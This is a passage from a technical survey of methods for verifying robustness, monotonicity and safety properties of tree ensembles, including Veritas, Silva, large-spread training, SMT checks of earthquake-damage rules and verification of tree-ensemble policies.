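Veritas always extends the partial combination with the highest bound, a strategy called A* search. Anything with a lower bound can wait, and often the search never has to return to it. On the three-tree model at ε = 1.5, the search goes like this:

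| Step | Combination extended | New combinations and their bounds | Highest bound left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | no leaves chosen: +4 | +4 |
| 1 | no leaves chosen | A1: 0; A2: +1; A3: −1 | +1 |
| 2 | A2 | A2 and B1: −1; A2 and B2: −2 | 0 |
| 3 | A1 | A1 and B1: −2; A1 and B2: −3 | −1 |

After three steps, every remaining bound is negative. This proves robustness before the search has completed any combination. If the search continued until a complete combination had the highest bound, that combination's score would be the exact maximum.

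To find counterexamples sooner, Veritas can multiply the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor w between 0 and 1, which favours nearly complete combinations. Every complete combination corresponds to actual inputs, so its score is a lower bound on the maximum. If the score is positive, those inputs are counterexamples. As the search continues, Veritas raises w and reuses its earlier work, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds narrows.

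Devos and colleagues also write that the true maximum is at most the score found divided by w. This can't hold for negative scores. A score of −1 with w = 0.5 would imply a maximum of at most −2, which is lower than the score already found. The mistake doesn't affect the other upper bound, which uses the full estimates.

The main robustness experiment for Veritas used 1,260 binary searches on a digit model with 50 trees of depth 5. Each search looked for the nearest input that the model would classify as a particular wrong digit, and each bound calculation could take up to ten seconds. Veritas gave a tighter score bound than merging in every calculation, but this improved the guaranteed distance in only 15.5% of the searches, and both methods gave the same distance in the rest. Veritas could also prove in 99% of cases that its distance was the exact minimum.

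To compare speed, Devos and colleagues measured how long Veritas took to match the best bound from merging. Veritas was faster in 98% of the calculations and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. This measure somewhat disadvantages merging, because Devos and colleagues let it run until it finished or hit the time or memory limit, whereas Chen and colleagues normally stop it after a few levels. The experiments didn't include a MILP solver.

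A second set of tests used 2,160 random problems on each of four datasets, with models of 25 to 500 trees and a limit of 30 seconds. The task was to find the model's highest output within a random range of inputs. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as merging. When it didn't, its upper and lower bounds were usually informative. On three of the datasets, the difference between the bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases. On a version of the HIGGS data, this was true in only 69% of cases, so large models remain difficult on some data. Veritas must also store every partial combination that it may need later, so a hard query can run out of memory before the time limit.

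### Working through the boxes with VoTE and Silva

VoTE, the verifier by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, lists every feasible leaf combination and checks the property on each, which works because the score is constant within a combination's box. The two-tree model at ε = 1.5 has five combinations to check. The approach suits many kinds of property, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Devos and colleagues write that VoTE struggles with data that has many features, such as digit images.

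Silva, a tool that Ranzato and Zanella published in 2020, uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. Silva represents these sets as boxes. When a threshold cuts through a box, the analysis has to consider each side separately.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, explain that using boxes loses no precision under L∞ distance but may lose some under other distances. For example, the inputs within L1 distance 2 of (4, 2) form a diamond. The smallest box around it contains (5, 4), where the two-tree model has a positive score. That point is outside the diamond, at L1 distance 3, so an analysis that replaces the diamond with the box would report a false alarm.

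Silva decides most queries quickly but can leave the rest undecided even with much more time. Calzavara and colleagues ran it on about 4,200 images of handwritten twos and sixes, using a forest of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6. With a limit of one second per image, 434 images were undecided. That number fell to 190 at one minute and 166 at three minutes, but raising the limit to ten minutes decided no more. Memory was also part of the problem. With ten minutes per image and a limit of 4 GB, Silva failed on 342 images.

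The methods differ in what they deliver if they stop early and if they finish:

| Method | Stopped early | Run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of highest leaves | – | bound |
| LP relaxation | – | bound |
| Multi-level merging | bound | exact |
| Veritas | upper and lower bounds | exact |
| VoTE | no proof | exact |
| Silva | no proof | exact for L∞, possible false alarms otherwise |

All of the exact methods can still take exponential time on some ensembles.

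### Ensembles with widely spaced thresholds

The alternative is to train a model that is easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues call this verifiable learning. Their version restricts how close together two trees' thresholds may be. The spread of an ensemble is

ψ = min |v − v′|,

where v and v′ are thresholds for the same feature in two different trees. The ensemble is large-spread for a given ε if ψ > 2ε. Thresholds within one tree can be as close together as training puts them.

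Under L∞, a feature can move between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. This interval has length 2ε, so in a large-spread ensemble it can't contain thresholds from two trees. Each feature can therefore affect the path through at most one tree. The changes that lead to the highest reachable leaf in one tree have no effect on the others, so an attacker can make all of these changes at once, and the simple sum from the beginning of this section is the exact maximum.

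The original two-tree model doesn't meet the condition at ε = 1.5. Its thresholds for x1 are 5 in tree A and 3.5 in tree B. Starting from 4, x1 can cross either threshold, but not both at once. If tree B used 1.5 instead of 3.5 for x1, and 7 instead of 4 for x2, the gaps between the two trees' thresholds would be 3.5 and 4, both larger than 2ε = 3. Only B2 would be reachable in tree B, so the sum would be 1 − 2 = −1, and an input such as (5, 2) would have that score.

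For boosted models, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* proves that the L∞ query takes time proportional to the number of nodes, with no search through combinations of leaves.

Under the L0, L1 and L2 norms, the trees still share one budget for changes. This is easy to handle in a forest that votes, because every vote counts equally. The verifier finds the smallest change that flips each tree's vote, sorts these changes by size and checks whether enough of the smallest ones fit within the budget to flip the majority. In a boosted model, the gain in score differs from tree to tree, so the knapsack problem arises again and the query stays NP-hard.

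The boosted verifier handles these distances with a table that records the largest possible gain in score from the first k trees, for each k and each whole-number budget. This is quick for L0, where the budget is a small number of features. For L1 and L2, the verifier multiplies the distances by a power of ten to make them whole numbers. If that would make the table too large, it can use fewer digits, rounding distances down and the budget up. It may then report a false alarm, but it can't miss a counterexample.

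### Training and accuracy

Calzavara and colleagues first tried to select suitable trees from an ordinary random forest. This failed because every pair of trees in their datasets violated the condition, since ordinary trees tend to reuse the same important features with the same thresholds. Their algorithm therefore adds trees one at a time and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a set number of rounds, it discards the new tree. Training usually took a few minutes or less, but a forest of 101 trees for web spam took about half an hour.

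For boosted models, the restriction applies during training. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use a threshold for the same feature within 2ε of it. Later trees can then compensate for the restriction, because boosting fits each tree to the remaining errors. At the largest ε in each study under L∞, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Large-spread forest | Ordinary boosted | Large-spread boosted |
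|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class digits | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Two-class Fashion-MNIST | 96% | 92% | 97% | 97% |
| Web spam | 94% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Malware | 98% | 88% | – | – |

The forests have 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6. They lost up to ten percentage points, while the boosted models had no measurable loss. Under L0 and L1, the boosted models lost up to three points.

In return, the forests became more robust. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of inputs classified correctly and robustly at ε = 0.015 rose from about 51% to 89%. With thresholds far apart, a small change to one feature can no longer change the predictions of many trees at once. Calzavara and colleagues also found that the large-spread forests rely more on features with widely scattered values, which an attacker must change by larger amounts to exploit.

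The accuracy lost by imposing the condition should depend on ε. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can use it at ε = 0.015, and at most three can at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.2, an image model with 784 pixels and 200 trees would have fewer than 12 pixels per tree on average. The digit experiments stop at ε = 0.03, so they don't show whether large-spread models remain accurate at ε = 0.2, the value Chen and colleagues used for their robustly trained digit model.

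Results on two Twitter spam datasets, with 15 and 25 features, suggest that the method can also work with few features. The large-spread models were at most two points less accurate than ordinary ones. One of the verified properties limits how far the score can fall when an attacker sets easily changed features, such as those of a spam account, to any values. All test inputs satisfied this property, and verifying each test set took at most eight seconds.

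The model is also trained for a particular ε. For a larger ε, the sum of the highest leaves is still a valid bound but may no longer be exact.

### Verifying a different model

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* compares verification times under L∞ by running Silva on ordinary boosted models with the same numbers of trees and nodes as the large-spread ones. The times are totals for 500 test inputs:

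| Dataset | ε | Silva, ordinary model | New verifier, large-spread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 172 s | 12 s |
| Two-class Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 290 s | 3 s |
| Two-class Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Two-class digits | 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |
| Two-class digits | 0.02 | 4 s | 4 s |
| Two-class digits | 0.03 | 3 s | 3 s |
| Web spam | 0.0004 | 216 s | 5 s |
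| Web spam | 0.0006 | 989 s | 4 s |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s |

At the largest ε for Fashion-MNIST, the new verifier was more than 800 times faster than Silva. On the digits, Silva was as fast or faster, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this. Times for different values of ε aren't directly comparable, because each ε has its own large-spread model, and these models may differ in size.

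The two tools verify different models, and a proof for the large-spread model doesn't carry over to the ordinary model that the developer first wanted. The speed-up therefore isn't a faster answer to the original question. Calzavara and colleagues justify a similar comparison for forests by saying that it compares "what we would do today", training an ordinary model and running Silva, with training a model for easy verification. On this view, the developer wants an accurate model with known robustness and doesn't need a particular set of trees.

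The boosted results support that argument where accuracy is equal. With a limit of ten seconds per input, Silva could show only that the ordinary web-spam model was correct and robust on 61% to 97% of inputs at ε = 0.0008. The exact figure for the large-spread model, which had the same 99% accuracy, was 96%. For Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.015, the figures were 47% to 89% for the ordinary model and 88% for the large-spread one. A developer free to choose between the models would have good reason to prefer the large-spread one in both cases.

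The argument is weaker for the forests that lost ten points of accuracy. It also doesn't help someone who has to check an existing model, such as an auditor examining a bank's credit-scoring system, because a proof about a retrained model wouldn't apply to the one the bank uses. For an existing model, the practical options are to compute a bound with merging or Veritas, or to run an exact method for longer.

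## Case studies that check a property over the whole input space

A query over the whole input space has no ε-box, so an encoder can delete only the leaves that contradict the property's conditions on the input. For example, if a property covers only houses with a living area of at least 7,000, the encoder can delete the leaves that only smaller houses reach. It can't delete any leaves when the property is that the price always stays below 10 million, because that property doesn't restrict the input.

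Properties that compare two inputs also need two copies of the model. Suppose we want to know whether raising x1 can ever lower the score of the two-tree model. The two inputs share x2, and a prime marks the values that belong to the second:

```
    x1 ≤ x1′
and wA  = if(x1 < 5,     if(x2 < 3, −3, −2),  +1)
and wB  = if(x1 < 3.5,   +1,  if(x2 < 4, −2, +0.5))
and wA′ = if(x1′ < 5,    if(x2 < 3, −3, −2),  +1)
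and wB′ = if(x1′ < 3.5,  +1,  if(x2 < 4, −2, +0.5))
and wA + wB > wA′ + wB′
```

One solution is x1 = 3, x1′ = 4 and x2 = 2, where the score falls from −2 to −5. The second copy doubles the length of the formula but squares the number of leaf combinations, because the solver must choose a leaf from every tree in each copy.

Checking robustness over the whole input space requires a new definition of robustness. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) point out in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* that no model can be robust at every input if its class boundary depends on a continuous feature, because two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close. They therefore adopt a definition that covers only confident predictions. If two inputs differ by at most ε in each feature, and the model's confidence in its prediction for the first exceeds κ, both must get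 the same class.

The two-tree model violates this property at κ = 0.9 for every ε above zero. The input (4.99, 3.99) has a score of −4 (98% confidence in the negative class), yet (5, 4) is positive. At κ = 0.99, only inputs with a score of −5 count. These are all more than 1 away from the positive region, so the property holds for every ε up to 1. A fairness version of the definition lets protected features such as race change freely and limits changes in the others to ε.

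### Four rules for earthquake damage

Kumar's earthquake models predict lateral spreading, in which the ground slides sideways towards an open edge such as a riverbank. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, 42% of which spread. There are four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge, slope, and the strength of the shaking as a multiple of gravity, g. The models should obey four rules:

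- **Rule A:** if the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, predict no spreading.
- **Rule B:** stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **Rule C:** if the site is more than 2.5 km from an open edge and the shaking is below 0.35 g, predict no spreading.
- **Rule D:** the same as rule C, but only where the slope is below 0.1%.

Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D, so D is informative only when C fails.

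In the main model, with 100 trees of depth 5, Z3 found a violation of each rule within a second. Kumar then tried monotone constraints, a training option that lets the prediction move in only one direction as a feature rises. The study also covers explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up values from lookup tables, one for each feature and one for each of several pairs of features.

| Model | Accuracy | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
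|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | 69.3% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| EBM, all four features constrained | 67.2% | broken | proved | proved | proved |

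Constraints fix the direction of a feature's effect but not the predicted probability itself, so the predicted risk can keep falling as groundwater gets deeper and still be above 50% at 5 m. The fully constrained EBM breaks rule A in this way, predicting a 50.3% probability of spreading at 5.003 m. It also loses much of its accuracy, considering that always predicting "no spreading" would be right for about 58% of the sites.

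Some violations are large. At one possible site with groundwater at 5.65 m, the unconstrained XGBoost model predicts spreading with 91% probability. SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the features, ranks groundwater depth as the least important of the four features at this site, so an engineer reading the explanation would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Testing can miss such defects too. Kumar searched for violations of rule C on a uniform grid with 200 values per feature, or 1.6 billion points, and found none, while Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lie in a strip 5 metres wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 km from an open edge, and neighbouring grid points are over 16 metres apart.

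The defects are therefore real, and a solver can find them quickly. Whether they matter depends on the rules, whose soundness no solver can check. Kumar describes the limits in rules A and C as specific to Christchurch. The unconstrained XGBoost model breaks rule A at every depth tried from 3 to 6 m, so that failure does not depend on the exact limit. But if the narrow strip contains all the violations of rule C, the solver would have proved that rule with a limit of 2.51 km instead of 2.5 km. Only four training sites meet the conditions of rule C, so the data give little basis for choosing the limit.

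Nor does passing all four rules make a model good. A model that always predicts "no spreading" would satisfy every one of them.

### Proving monotonicity one tree at a time

Rule B is the slowest of the four to prove because it compares two inputs. Proving it with two copies of the constrained XGBoost model took 480 seconds. Kumar also proved it by checking each of the 100 trees separately, which took 0.6 seconds in total.

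The shortcut is valid because the score is the sum of the trees' outputs. If no tree's output falls when the shaking increases and the other three features stay fixed, the sum can't fall either. Each check involves only one tree, so the solver never has to search combinations of leaves across trees. A tree with 32 leaves has just 496 pairs of leaves to compare.

The reverse does not hold, because a rise in one tree can outweigh a fall in another. Suppose we change tree B's first threshold in the two-tree model from 3.5 to 5. Raising x1 past 5 then lowers tree B's output by 3 or 0.5, depending on x2, but raises tree A's output by at least 3. The total never falls, although tree B fails its own check. A failed tree therefore doesn't settle whether the whole model has the property, and we have to return to the two-copy query or check larger groups of trees together.

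The method worked on the constrained model because XGBoost applies the constraint inside every tree, so each tree should pass. The proof therefore mainly confirms that the library enforced the constraint. An unconstrained model will usually contain some trees that fail. If the model as a whole also violates monotonicity, the two-copy query can still be quick, as it was for the unconstrained XGBoost model. The difficult case is a model that is monotone as a whole even though some of its trees are not.

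Kumar overlooks this limit once, when reporting that the unconstrained EBM breaks rule B because its table for shaking has 272 segments that violate monotonicity. The tables for pairs of features could in principle offset these violations. The conclusion is still right, because a separate test of unconstrained EBMs found actual violations in 116 of 120 sampled site profiles.

### Why four features keep the times short

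As in the earlier example with four features, there are few enough cells to try them all. The XGBoost model's tests create at most 571⁴ cells, or about 10¹¹. At a million runs per second, trying every cell would take about 30 hours and would settle rules A, C and D exactly without a solver.

Having few features doesn't guarantee a fast answer, however. Finding a violation of rule C in the unconstrained EBM required a specialised solver for linear real arithmetic and took 1,331 seconds, about 7,000 times as long as for XGBoost. The EBM's tables become a formula with roughly 26,000 if-then-else nodes, more than ten times as many as in the formula for the XGBoost model.

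Kumar expects models with more features to need further simplification before a solver can handle them. The sub-second times are therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to check, say, a credit model with fifty features. Proof times already vary widely for the house-price models of Sato and colleagues, where one proof took almost three hours with 15 features and shallower trees.

### Enclosing violations in an input filter

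One counterexample is enough to reject a model, but a developer who wants to use the model anyway needs to know where all the violations are. Sato and colleagues call the solver repeatedly to enclose them in boxes. A filter can then send any input inside a box to separate software. The procedure has four steps:

1. The solver finds one violating input, which becomes the starting box.
2. The procedure tries to extend the box in each direction, by 1% of the feature's range at a time. If the solver finds a violation in the added slice, the box grows to include it.
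3. When no direction yields another violation, the solver searches outside the box. A new violation starts a new box, and an "unsatisfiable" result proves that the boxes contain every violation.
4. Slices without violations suggest where to cut the boxes into smaller pieces, and the solver discards any piece that contains no violation. The procedure makes these cuts as it completes each box.

For the rule that a living area of at least 7,000 implies a price of at least 500,000, this took 822 solver calls and about 1,064 seconds on a model with 100 trees of depth 3. Calls averaged only 1.3 seconds, so the long running time came mostly from the number of calls. The result was a single box, which cutting reduced to 74% of its original volume. The rule that the price always exceeds 50,000 took 1,097 calls and gave two boxes.

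The boxes also contain harmless inputs. The box for the first rule covers living areas from 6,977 to 13,540 and any number of bedrooms from 0 to 33. A filter based on it would block much of the input space for very big houses, including many combinations of features that no real house has.

Larger steps need fewer calls but give looser boxes. Sato and colleagues tried coarser settings on a model with 180 trees, which cut the time for the 50,000 rule from 23.5 to 7.6 hours but nearly tripled the total volume of the boxes.

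A simpler safeguard is to run the model and check whether its output obeys the rule. Running a tree ensemble takes very little time, and checking the output blocks only actual violations. Sato and colleagues prefer the filter because it acts before the model runs. The boxes may be more useful for showing developers where a model fails and what training data to add.

### Tree ensembles that choose actions

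An action policy maps the current state of a system to the next action. A tree ensemble can serve as a policy if it scores every action and the policy takes the one with the highest score. Verifying the policy means checking whether any sequence of its decisions can lead from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one. In one benchmark, based on a logistics problem at Airbus, aircraft parts arrive in one order and leave for the factory in another. A state is unsafe if every storage rack is full.

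*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) groups states that give the same answers to a few yes-or-no conditions. For each action and pair of groups, a solver checks whether the policy can take that action in some state of the first group and arrive in the second. If no chain of such steps leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. A chain may be a false alarm, because consecutive steps can rely on different states in the same group. If so, the method adds conditions to split the groups and tries again.

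For the individual checks, they use Veritas, the search tool for tree ensembles, which accepts only an interval for each variable. They express other constraints as extra trees. To encode y − x = 3, for example, they add trees that lower the score of the action under test in any state that violates the constraint, by enough that the action can't have the highest score.

Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and Gurobi, except on the smallest block-stacking tasks, where Gurobi was comparably fast. The policies had 5 to 30 trees with depths from 4 to 15, and each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. These ensembles are much smaller than those in most robustness studies, but one safety proof needs many solver calls.

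Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, avoid the grouping. They store whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent true/false functions. Starting from all permitted starting states, the search computes every state the policy can reach in one more step, and repeats until it meets an unsafe state or finds nothing new. The fastest version works out the policy's choices only for the states it has just reached. On the earlier benchmarks with whole-number variables, some of its times were:

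| Block-stacking task | Trees | Depth | Symbolic search | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 4 | 20 | 4 | 2 s | 4 s |
| Size 6 | 20 | 8 | 138 s | 3,153 s |
| Size 8 | 5 | 6 | 10 s | unsolved |
| Size 8 | 30 | 8 | 1,459 s | 12,140 s |
| Size 8 | 20 | 8 | unsolved | unsolved |

Out of 30 policies, this version solved 27 and predicate abstraction solved 26. Other versions of the symbolic search solved two more. The one unsolved policy has 20 trees of depth 8, but a policy with 30 trees of the same depth was solved, so ensemble size alone doesn't predict how much computation verification takes. The search proved that the unsolved policy can't reach an unsafe state within 28 steps.

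Even a single tree can be hard to verify over many steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) follows boxes of reachable states through a simulated environment. At every step, the tree's thresholds cut the boxes into pieces, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the tree, the number of state variables and the number of steps. When the proof fails, VESPA retrains the policy from the states that led to the failure. In a task where a car must climb out of a valley within 200 steps, this turned an unsafe policy into a provably safe one in 53 of 60 runs.

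On a pole-balancing task, retraining raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still well short of 200. One policy earned nearly the maximum reward but was proved safe for only 27 steps. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the boxes can include states that the policy never reaches.

### Counting the sensitive regions

A sensitivity query returns a single pair of inputs, so a developer can't tell from it whether such pairs are rare. XCount, a tool by Naik and colleagues, counts the sensitive cells of the input space. A cell is sensitive if changing only the chosen features, and crossing at most d thresholds, can change the score by more than a set margin.

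When x1 is the chosen feature, d = 1 and the margin is 3.5, two of the two-tree model's nine cells are sensitive. Both have x2 below 3, where crossing x1 = 5 changes the score from −5 to −1. No other single crossing changes the score by more than 3.

XCount splits the problem by fixing the chosen features in both copies of the model, which makes many branches unreachable. It represents each smaller problem as a decision diagram and uses random sampling to avoid counting a cell twice. In the experiments, each estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 instances within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, while the best general-purpose counting tool finished 721. The models had at most 100 trees of depth 6, so counting reaches its limits on much smaller models than the search for a single pair does.

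Naik and colleagues used the counts to study regularisation, a training penalty that discourages needless splits. Across 78 combinations of model settings and features, stronger regularisation tended to reduce the number of sensitive cells, with almost no effect on predictive performance.

They also suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Counting cells is a questionable way to measure this, because a narrow cell between two nearly equal thresholds counts as much as a very wide one. Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same, and their method gives upper and lower bounds on that share whenever the run stops. But real applicants are not spread evenly over the input space, so a model could pass a 1% limit under either measure and still treat many of them inconsistently.
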